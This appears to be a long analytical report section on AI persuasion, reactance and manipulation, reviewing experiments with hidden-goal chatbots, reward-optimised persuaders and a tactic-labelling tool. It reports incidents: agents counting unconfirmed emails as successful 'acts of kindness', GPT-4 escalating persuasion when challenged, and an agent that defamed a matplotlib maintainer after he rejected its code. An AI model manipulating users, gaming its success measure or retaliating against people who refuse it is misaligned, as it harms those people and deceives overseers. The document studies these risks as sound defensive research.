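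The protesters are a poor guide to either trend because they were the users who cared enough about GPT-4o to post about it in the week it was withdrawn. Users who found the model annoying had no reason to use the hashtag, and Altman's promise of a replacement "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o" suggests that such users existed.

People can also want to keep an assistant without obeying it. The posts in Lai's study show people defending GPT-4o's existence, but the data don't show whether they followed its advice more readily than other users. In the field experiment that paid Americans to use a chatbot, even trust rose only slightly over the first four weeks. To find out whether attachment weakens resistance, researchers would need to follow new users for many months, measure both, and include some requests that users ought to refuse.

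## Persuaders trained on results: do they learn to avoid reactance?

OpenAI changed its later models after users protested about GPT-4o, but training can adjust a system to people's reactions without anyone reading a complaint. A developer might reward a system for changing minds or for keeping people on an app. If tactics that provoke reactance earn less of that reward, training will make them rarer, even if nobody intends this or knows what reactance is.

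A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a company wants its calendar agent to sell a premium plan. The agent can pitch the plan bluntly ("You must upgrade today") or softly ("Would the premium plan help? It would have caught Wednesday's clash"). In training, it gains one point for each sale and loses two for each user who leaves within a week.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 users | Blunt pitch | Soft pitch |
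|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 | 110 |
| Users who leave within a week | 50 | 10 |
| Reward | 20 | 90 |

The blunt pitch makes more sales than the soft one but has a lower reward per user (0.02 versus 0.09). Suppose each round of training multiplies each pitch's share of the agent's messages by one plus its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. An agent that starts with an even split would use the soft pitch 66% of the time after 10 rounds and 97% after 50.

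This result depends on the backlash coming soon enough to affect the reward. If the same users left after two months, the rewards would be 120 for the blunt pitch and 110 for the soft one, and training would slowly come to favour the blunt pitch. The soft pitch also has to sell enough plans. If it had sold only 30, its reward would have been 10, and training would have favoured the blunt one. Some effective tactics do seem to cause little backlash, such as the polite requests at the lift and the curiosity hook that kept people talking to a companion app without making them want to quit.

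A persuader also learns to avoid reactance only if reactance lowers the result it is trained on. In the thermostat experiment, "must" made people angrier than "might" but didn't detectably reduce acceptance, so training a system on acceptance wouldn't teach it to avoid "must". Angry replies might even help a companion app that is scored on the number of messages. This weakens reactance as a safeguard, because training tends to remove the tactics that people resist effectively, and the reactance that remains mostly doesn't change what people do.

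### Gemini with a hidden goal

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much a persuader gains from recognisable manipulation. They ran nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants rated their view of a public policy, divided imaginary money between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The rest chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues from a list of eight, including guilt, fear, false urgency and blaming other groups. In the other, they gave it the same goal without the cues and told it not to deceive anyone.

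Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The table shows the percentage who changed their beliefs or took each action, calculated from the published counts. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or on the side the model or cards argued for, and moved at least half the remaining distance to that side's end of the scale. "Switched" covers people who started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

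| Outcome | Gemini, told to use cues | Gemini, goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 56 | 55 | 47 |
| Policy: switched | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40 | 39 | 34 |
| Policy: donated | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Finance: strengthened | 49 | 42 | 17 |
| Finance: switched | 65 | 62 | 35 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Finance: staked their bonus | 62 | 60 | 52 |
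| Health: strengthened | 59 | 50 | 58 |
| Health: switched | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11 | 10 | 10 |

In policy and finance, Gemini changed beliefs more than the cards did, but the manipulative cues added little. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a cue when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. Yet the two versions made almost equal shares of people switch sides. The instruction to use cues made a statistically significant difference to only three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health.

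The health result may have little to do with guilt or fear. People rated the goal-only version less knowledgeable on health (2.78 out of 5) than the version with cues (3.32), while both scored above 4 on policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety guardrails made the model stick closely to its instructions on health, leaving it less engaging. Telling it to use cues might just have made it livelier. This explanation is hard to check because they counted cues only in the policy conversations.

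Behaviour changed less than beliefs. Gemini got more people to sign petitions and stake their bonuses than the cards did, but it made no detectable difference to donations or to either health action. Staking the bonus is also weak evidence of harm, because the money could double, stay the same or halve, and many people would consider that a good bet.

The individual cues are better evidence of what training might select. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model wanted in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on institutions and other people around the user. Reactance could explain this, since guilt puts pressure on the user, while blaming someone else does not threaten the user's freedom to choose. But the model may also have appealed to guilt when someone was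 already resisting. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of tests, and the AI system that identified the cues agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult cases.

If the correlations are causal, a system rewarded for changing minds would use less guilt and more scapegoating, which would annoy its users less without making it more honest with them.

On policy, people rated the model with cues as slightly less balanced than the one without (3.50 against 3.70 out of 5), but about as helpful (4.24 against 4.25). User complaints would therefore have given a developer little reason to choose one version over the other.

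The results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from the British or Americans in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in only 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indians were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to take both kinds of action. On policy, Americans strengthened their beliefs and donated more often than the British. These comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, so they show how readily people in each country changed their minds or acted, but not how well AI manipulation worked on them.

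### Choosing the reply most likely to work

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the selection argument because they optimised persuaders on measured results. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a policy before and after.

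The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how far a reply will shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. A draft likely to make the person hold their opinion more firmly should get a low score, even if no one has labelled it as controlling.

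For two open Llama models, this selection increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller model's average shift rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts varied too little for the reward model's selection to help much.

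Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Training a model with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

Personalisation increased persuasion less than many people feared. Giving models information such as a person's initial attitude, their reasons for it, age and politics added 0.43 points on average. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI system will adapt to each user's resistance as a psychotherapist does. However, the information did not include trait reactance.

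### Facts did better than gentleness

The reward model mostly improved persuasion when it also increased the number of facts in a conversation. For the Llama models, it added an average of 1.15 checkable claims. Across eight prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as they could.

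Facts may provoke less reactance than orders because they let readers draw their own conclusions, but they may also persuade for reasons unrelated to reactance. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories, should provoke about as little reactance as any method, but in these experiments it was less persuasive than the basic instruction.

Optimising for persuasion also made the models less accurate. Selection by the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.22 percentage points. Telling models to focus on facts caused a larger drop. Under that instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of claims inaccurate.

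The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. A developer could therefore try to penalise falsehoods without making the model much less persuasive. Users are unlikely to penalise falsehoods themselves, though. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people felt it had made things up (r = .05).

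That paper also has the newest results, from models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers didn't train these models to persuade, but they told them to use the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in 2025. Choosing a prompt by its results is also a simple form of selection. The models changed opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters then received transcripts of their conversations showing how much each had changed the other person's opinion. Afterward they made 54% more checkable claims, but their one-percentage-point improvement in persuasion could be due to chance.

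When the researchers made the AI write short, slow messages like a person's, instead of its usual replies averaging nearly 300 words, people enjoyed the conversation less, felt less understood and changed their minds less. There is no sign in these results that the more persuasive version put people off, though one might expect such long replies to feel like lectures. However, enjoyment isn't a measure of reactance, and someone can enjoy an argument while feeling pushed.

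The advantage extended to real money when people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or a professional fundraiser. Talking to Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while talking to a fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. People also found Claude more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to.

### A newer study with an older model

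Training on results does not always help. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in stages and had 835 Americans read political arguments from different versions of it. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds much more than the other.

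The second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained version. The third stage, which directly rewarded the more successful argument, added only 0.03. Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse, with imitation doing almost nothing and selection by results helping.

Two differences between the methods might explain this. Dalmiere and colleagues drew the pairs from the same collection the model had already been trained on, so the last stage added little new information. Their participants also read finished texts, whereas the British participants had conversations in which the reward model could respond to what they had just said. With about 175 people in each group, the Dalmiere experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. It shows that training on which arguments worked doesn't guarantee a better persuader, but it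 is weak evidence that selection fails in general.

### Covert goals and visible tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also compared an assistant that had only a hidden goal with one that was given tactics as well. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One assistant tried to help, a second secretly steered the user towards a harmful option, and a third did the same but also had a list of psychological strategies to use.

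In the purchase decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the covert agent, 60% with the covert agent that also had strategies, and 28% with the helpful assistant. The abstract gives 36% for the helpful assistant, but the gap is large either way. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13%.

The strategies may have made the influence easier to spot. In their comments on the purchase decisions, 28.9% of people (about 11) mentioned signs of ulterior motives when the agent used strategies, compared with 13.2% (about 5) when it had only a hidden goal. With so few people, the difference could be chance. The researchers also didn't ask directly about ulterior motives, so others may have been suspicious without mentioning it. If the difference is real, a company that trained its agent on both purchases and complaints would have had reason to drop the strategies.

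When choosing its own strategies, the agent tried to make the user feel good in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems, but used guilt in only 2% and 5%. It had received no reward for avoiding anger in this experiment, so a preference for pleasant tactics can come from a model's existing training. Not every model shows this preference, as GPT-4 argued harder when consultants challenged its answers.

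### Training against other language models

Developers might prefer to train a persuader on simulated users, because they cost less than people and don't complain. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to choose among eleven tactics, including flattery, repetition, scarcity and appeals to authority. But the targets were also language models, and the persuader had to get them to accept false facts, such as that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris rather than Munich.

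For each of 3,000 facts, the researchers generated messages using different tactics and recorded which ones succeeded. They then trained the persuader to prefer messages that had worked over those that had failed. No single tactic was best in every case, so they thought choosing between them would help.

The gains were small and uneven. Without instructions to use a particular tactic, the success rate rose from 29.0% to 30.2% for Llama and from 68.1% to 69.6% for Falcon, but fell from 44.4% to 40.8% for Qwen. The mix of tactics changed more. For example, Falcon's use of flattery fell from 566 of 1,919 messages to 343, while messages that framed the claim favourably rose from 229 to 343.

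Flattery was one of the least effective tactics against these language-model targets. Yet in the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery had the most consistent link with success when AI advisers argued with people. A persuader trained on language models might therefore unlearn a tactic that works on people. It would also learn little about reactance unless the simulated users reacted against pressure as people do.

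Akbulut and colleagues also found that when Gemini had only a hidden goal, 22.3% of its replies to simulated participants contained a manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% of its replies to real people. Different instructions may explain part of the gap, because the researchers could prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read its replies. But a developer who tested a persuader only on simulated users could easily misjudge how it would treat real customers.

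### When people don't know who is persuading them, or why

If perceived agency increases reactance, an AI system might avoid resistance by passing as a human or as an ordinary source of information. But the evidence that hiding the AI makes messages more persuasive is weak. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. In Liu's quiz, people usually guessed that Claude was an AI, and it still persuaded them more than humans did.

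People object to AI persuasion in principle. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The conversation would be with either a human or a chatbot, and its stated purpose was either to inform or to persuade.

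People saw the campaign's stated aim of persuading them as a much greater threat to their freedom than its use of AI. Stating that aim raised the perceived threat by about half a standard deviation in both countries, while using a chatbot raised it by only 0.11 standard deviations in the United States and 0.17 in Britain. The researchers had expected each to strengthen the other's effect, but found no sign of this. Using a chatbot made the outreach less acceptable, by about as much as the persuasive aim did, yet people were just as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a human.

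A campaign that trained its chatbot to start conversations would therefore have little reason to hide that it was an AI, but the chatbot might learn not to mention that it aims to persuade. "We'd like to hear your views on immigration" should feel less threatening than "We'd like to change your mind about immigration". A law that requires only an AI label would allow this omission. It's less clear that hiding the aim would help once people were talking. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, the openly persuasive conversation changed far more minds than the covert version.

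Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also found a backlash that a reward based on single conversations would not capture. Both the chatbot and the persuasive aim made people more inclined to avoid future campaign contact and less favourable towards the organisation responsible. People might also avoid other campaigns that had used neither. Participants were reacting to a written description, so nobody actually avoided a campaign, but the results show how selection could continue to favour a tactic that people resent.

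### Five agents at once

Several agents that agree with each other can add social pressure, even if each one is polite. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The agents shared the person's view on one issue and opposed it on the other. The arguments were the same in every group, so the groups differed only in the number of agents.

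Several agents made people feel more pressure to conform than one agent did, and moved their opinions further towards the agents' position. But five agents had no more influence than three, and more people in the five-agent group moved away from that position. Song and colleagues call this reversal polarization, and reactance is one possible explanation.

The result looks like a boomerang effect, but each group had only about 31 people, and opinions can drift between two surveys for other reasons. A comparison group that read the arguments without any agents would help separate these explanations. Measuring the perceived threat to freedom would also help, since people might simply have been suspicious that five programs agreed so neatly.

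Even if the reversal was reactance, a persuader could easily avoid it. Developers set the number of agents, and one who compared changes in opinion would choose three over five. People would then still feel some group pressure, but less of the excess that had made others rebel.

### What has not been measured

No published study seems to have measured reactance while training a persuader. The experiments that selected replies or arguments by their results did not measure whether people felt angry or pressured. They can show that a system became more persuasive, but not whether it did so by provoking less reactance.

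Researchers could test this by rewarding a model for changing people's opinions, then using the usual scales to measure anger and perceived threat to freedom after people talk with each successive version. If the selection argument is right, threat and anger should fall as persuasion rises, even when the number of facts stays the same. If persuasion rose while both stayed level, that would count against the argument. A second model, trained on whether people were still using it months later, would show whether slower backlash also matters.

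Most of the systems in these experiments are also old. Hackenburg and colleagues finished collecting data in May 2025, and their newest models were GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and a version of GPT-4o. Dalmiere and colleagues published their study in October 2026 but used a small model from 2024. Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 suggest that newer models remain highly persuasive, but they don't show what would happen if a developer trained such a model on its effects on people.

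Newer agents also work with the same person for longer. A developer could reward one for a year of subscriptions and approvals as well as for the outcome of a single chat. A blunt pitch that led users to leave two months later would then reduce the agent's reward, so training would push the agent harder to avoid causing even resentment that builds slowly.

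## After a refusal: consultants checking GPT-4 and maintainers turning down an AI agent

An agent that works with someone for a year can also ask again after they say no. Most experiments on reactance end with the participant's first answer, so they can't show whether someone who refused once would refuse again. Some evidence comes from consultancy staff who questioned GPT-4's advice and from programmers who objected to what autonomous agents sent them.

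### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to work on a business problem. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the employees had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and studied how GPT-4 replied when 72 consultants tried to check its answers.

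Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* counts 132 challenges, in which consultants checked a fact, exposed an inconsistency or disagreed outright. Both it and Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) put the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 may have been only those who challenged GPT-4, in which case about seven in ten never did.

According to Walsh, GPT-4's replies escalated in three steps, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". It first gave more statistics to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but kept the recommendation. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of tactics, combining claims to credibility with more arguments and friendlier language. In one reply, it apologised for "the confusion" and then blamed the consultant for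 not providing any financial data.

The three steps may describe only a few conversations. The 72 consultants made 132 challenges, an average of fewer than two each, so most can't have gone through all three steps unless a single challenge ran over several messages.

None of the tactics uses controlling language. A consultant who reads "You are correct in your assessment" seems to have won the argument, even though the recommendation hasn't changed. Because such a reply leaves the decision with the consultant, reactance theory predicts little resistance to it.

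Walsh doesn't report how many consultants gave way, though Randazzo told Walsh that the person is persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. The publisher's summary of the researchers' MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Validating LLM Output?*, states only that the extra data and analyses "could" convince people to override their judgement. The study is therefore evidence of how GPT-4 responded to challenges, but not of how often people stuck to their objections. To measure that, researchers could randomly give some consultants a model that reconsiders its answer when challenged, then compare the two groups' final recommendations.

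Downes, a writer on education technology, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, a conscientious junior analyst would also produce more data to defend a recommendation. This is a fair objection to calling every defence manipulation. A model that changed its answer whenever it was challenged would also be useless for checking, because it would abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones. It is more worrying when GPT-4 admitted an error, called it minor and kept its conclusion. Even then, this is only a problem if the error affected the conclusion, and Walsh gives no count of how often it did.

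### Thank-you emails from AI Village

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received an email thanking him for more than four decades of work. It came from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as part of AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. The goal that week was to do random acts of kindness.

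In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the incident from the project's logs. The agent found Pike's email address in the record of a change to Go's code, wrote six paragraphs of praise and sent them through Gmail. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," Pike wrote on Bluesky. Gizmodo also covered the incident in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness*.

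The email contained no request, so Pike had nothing to refuse. In his post, he attacked the AI industry for its spending, its effect on the planet and the damage he thinks it does to society. He would probably have scored near the top on the anger items of a reactance scale, but he didn't complain that anyone had taken a choice away from him.

Other recipients did tell the agents to stop. The project's own page, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), includes Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary of the week, which may contain mistakes. According to the summary, the developer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, replied only "Stop."

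The organisers had told the agents that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, but the agents counted emails in their Sent folders instead. One agent had reached 157 acts by Christmas Day, while the summary mentions only one confirmed warm reply, from a woman with a chair-caning business. Most people who don't want an email ignore it, and the agents counted those ignored emails as successes.

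The complaints worked quickly. By 26 December, Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, had told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. He then banned them from proposing or commenting on code on GitHub, where many programmers share their work. Binksmith admitted the email rule should have come earlier. In two weeks that autumn, the project's agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, mostly to addresses they had made up.

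Pike's anger probably helped to protect other people, since Binksmith cited it and the wider criticism as reasons for the new rule. But it did so by influencing the people running the agents. The emails named the project, so the recipients knew whom to blame, and several were famous enough for their complaints to attract attention.

Not everyone objects to such messages. Fast Company Middle East reports that an academic named Shevlin, who also received an unsolicited email from an agent, thought it unusual and saw it as a sign of emerging relationships between humans and AI.

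### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions, so the project began to require a human who understood the change to vouch for any new code.

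In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was meant for human contributors.

The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". It had searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) reports that it also linked to the post in the public discussion of its proposal, writing, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent later apologised but kept proposing changes to other projects.

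The agent's anonymous operator came forward later that month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. But he had given the agent a personality file that told it to push back when necessary and included the lines "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" He said that when the agent reported negative feedback, he told it to "act more professional". He left it running for six days after the post appeared.

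Shambaugh believes him. In a later post, Shambaugh shows that the agent was active for 59 hours straight and published its attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that the agent was running by itself, but it doesn't rule out a single instruction from the operator. Either way, the agent did not need much encouragement, since its instructions contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

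### Reactance, a policy or annoyance?

Shambaugh turned down the code because of a policy, before the agent had put any pressure on him, so reactance to that pressure can't have caused his refusal. In his second post, he adds that the project had reserved the task for new programmers. He had spent longer describing it and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to make the change himself. He did this to teach newcomers, and he thought the lesson would be wasted on an agent.

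His response to the attack doesn't look much like reactance either. He found it "funny, almost endearing" to see agents get angry, but wrote that terror was the right response to what had happened. The maintainers also discussed the change further and concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine. This suggests they could still judge the proposal on its merits, although they had already rejected it and weren't under much pressure to change their minds.

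Van Rossum's "Stop" and Abramov's complaint are both closer to annoyance at unwanted messages. Spam wastes people's attention even when it doesn't limit their choices. A spam filter would have satisfied both men, but it wouldn't help someone who resents an order from an assistant they have chosen to use.

The agent's post may also have aroused reactance in other people, in the agent's favor. It described Shambaugh as a gatekeeper denying others the freedom to contribute, and readers who saw only that version had a reason to resent him. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post, though commenters are a poor sample of readers. An agent doesn't have to persuade the person who refused it if it can turn others against them.

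### What the refusals cost

In most of the experiments, people could refuse a robot or a chatbot without facing any consequences. Shambaugh, by contrast, spent hours on the day of the attack writing a public reply, which he could do because he had the time and already understood how such agents work. He had also already removed his personal information from data brokers' records and frozen his credit reports. A maintainer without these advantages might have found the post much more frightening.

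The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. The site later admitted that AI had produced them, withdrew the article and apologised. Shambaugh now worries that a future employer's AI system will find the original post and report that he is prejudiced.

The attack failed to get the code into matplotlib, but Shambaugh thinks it "would be effective today against the right person". No one has measured whether other maintainers became more willing to approve an agent's code after seeing what happened to him, and if they did, their approvals would look like ordinary consent.

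### Labels inside the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could help people resist an AI system's manipulation as it happened. Their interface, DISARM, labels manipulative tactics in a chatbot's messages.

In the study, 488 American adults rated how true they thought several statements were, then chose a topic to discuss with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. Each participant sent between seven and ten messages, but only 238 had DISARM.

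After the chatbot's third reply, this group saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name, how it might affect the reader and what motive it could serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label showed the share of replies that had used a tactic.

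Smith and colleagues based the design on interviews with 12 people who tried an earlier version. The interviewees ignored a panel that listed every tactic, because it was too much to read during a conversation. They also took less interest in the labels when the chatbot's manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the manipulation subtler for the main study. The researchers kept interruptions to a minimum, partly because they worried that repeated warnings would themselves cause reactance. Smith School of Business gives a similar reason for the mixed record of warning flags on fake news.

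People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a difference of half a standard deviation. DISARM users also rated the chatbot's intentions much lower (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and were less inclined to act on its advice. Smith and colleagues didn't observe whether anyone followed the advice.

This is a much larger effect than reactance usually has on persuasion. In the health studies, the anger that forceful wording provoked reduced persuasion by roughly 0.1 standard deviations, though the comparison is rough because the situations were very different. The group without DISARM had only their own resistance to rely on. They rated the advice 4.3 out of 7 for bias, so many probably suspected something, but they still moved a long way towards the chatbot's position.

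Smith and colleagues then sorted the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent into categories, with some messages falling into more than one. The last column shows how the share of a person's messages in each category correlated with their movement towards the chatbot's goal.

| What the user did | Share of messages | Correlation with movement towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Continued without pushback | 40.5% | .28 |
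| Argued with the content | 28.4% | –.13 |
| Redirected the chatbot or set limits | 24.0% | –.13 |
| Expressed doubt, discomfort or anger | 7.0% | –.22 |
| Challenged its motives | 4.6% | –.08 (not significant) |

Only 13 messages were openly hostile, and only eight ordered the chatbot to stop manipulating. Most of the emotional messages expressed disbelief. DISARM therefore seems to have worked mainly by making people doubt the chatbot, which is closer to persuasion knowledge than to reactance, although the researchers didn't measure reactance. People held on to their beliefs fairly well even though two in five messages contained no pushback. The correlations can't show that arguing helped, because people who found the chatbot unconvincing had more reason to argue. The researchers didn't sort the messages from the other group, so it isn't clear whether DISARM made people push back more often.

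### Limits of the DISARM result

Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the result could also mean that DISARM made people distrust all advice. Testing this would require having some DISARM users talk to an honest chatbot. Participants may also have guessed from the many warnings that they were expected to resist.

The chatbot was also easier to resist than GPT-4 or MJ Rathbun, because it was instructed to back off when a user resisted and to use no tactic more than three times. The experiment therefore shows that labels help against hidden influence, but it doesn't show whether they help people resist a system that keeps trying to persuade them.

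DISARM's biggest practical problem is the source of its labels. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan stating which tactic it would use, and DISARM displayed that tactic. No manipulative company would hand over such a plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone, by having two researchers label 100 replies. The researchers' agreement with each other scored between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them scored between 0.01 and 0.11. A real version of DISARM would need a much better detector, or a law that gave an independent checker access to the system's instructions.

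Smith and colleagues also warn that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people enough that they keep talking to a system they should leave. Someone using a companion app might stay for another hour because the label on each clingy message makes them feel safe.

### Checking outside the chat

The consultancy researchers recommend that people check an AI system's claims outside the chat. This should help because any further statistics GPT-4 provides are not independent evidence for its first answer. A consultant who looks up a brand's sales in the company's accounts can check the answer without having to judge how persuasive GPT-4's explanation is or notice any tactics in it.

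People don't seem to do this much on their own. The DISARM users had an explicit warning, but only 21 of their 1,927 messages asked for sources or proof. Some may have looked things up in another window, but the study didn't record that. Organisations could make the check part of the job, for example by requiring a figure from the accounts before anyone can approve a recommendation.

The consultancy study didn't test this advice. The best support comes from the quiz experiments, where people resisted a bad adviser much better once they learned the correct answers. Looking something up gives similar feedback, but only for claims with a checkable answer, so it would help more with a brand's past sales than with its prospects.

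The researchers also suggest "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another system's output. A judge can object repeatedly without getting tired or embarrassed. But it may make the same mistakes as the first system, and DISARM's failed classifier shows that spotting manipulation is hard for a model. Judges are likely to be more useful for checking sums and facts than for telling consultants when flattery is influencing them.

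### Making refusal the default

A rule can spare people from having to resist at all. Matplotlib's policy let maintainers reject the agent's proposal without weighing its arguments. The policy would have applied equally to a politely worded proposal, which matters if training makes persuaders less obtrusive. It also made the refusal less personal, although the agent still attacked Shambaugh personally.

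There is less evidence for rules than for DISARM. Matplotlib's rule held in one well-documented case, and no one compared the project with similar ones that lacked such a rule. But the rule held against an agent that didn't accept the refusal, a situation that neither DISARM nor most of the reactance experiments tested.

Rules have their own weaknesses. Matplotlib's depends on knowing which contributions come from agents. MJ Rathbun's website openly described it as an agent, but an operator who hid this might have got the code past the policy, leaving the maintainers to judge the code on its merits. The rule also turns away good code along with bad. Reactance similarly leads people to reject good advice, but the maintainers knowingly accepted this drawback and can change the rule if it excludes too much good code.

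AI Village's rule instead lets agents email only people who have contacted them first, so people can refuse by ignoring the agents. Binksmith at first reported that the agents were complying. But Willison points out that they have free use of a computer, so only the instruction prevents them from opening another email account.

Someone also has to be answerable for an agent that breaks the rules. Van Rossum's complaint reached people who could change the agents' instructions within a day. Shambaugh had no one to complain to until the operator chose to come forward, anonymously. Shambaugh wants laws that require AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable for what their agents do, and oblige platforms to enforce these rules.

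An equivalent rule for the calendar agent would stop it from asking the woman again once she has decided to keep her dentist's appointment on Wednesday, unless something changed, such as the time of the meeting. An unanswered request would also count as a refusal. The agent's maker would have to build this limit into the software, because the agent might not follow an instruction in plain language. The maker would also have to accept that some users will miss meetings they would have moved if the agent had asked twice.
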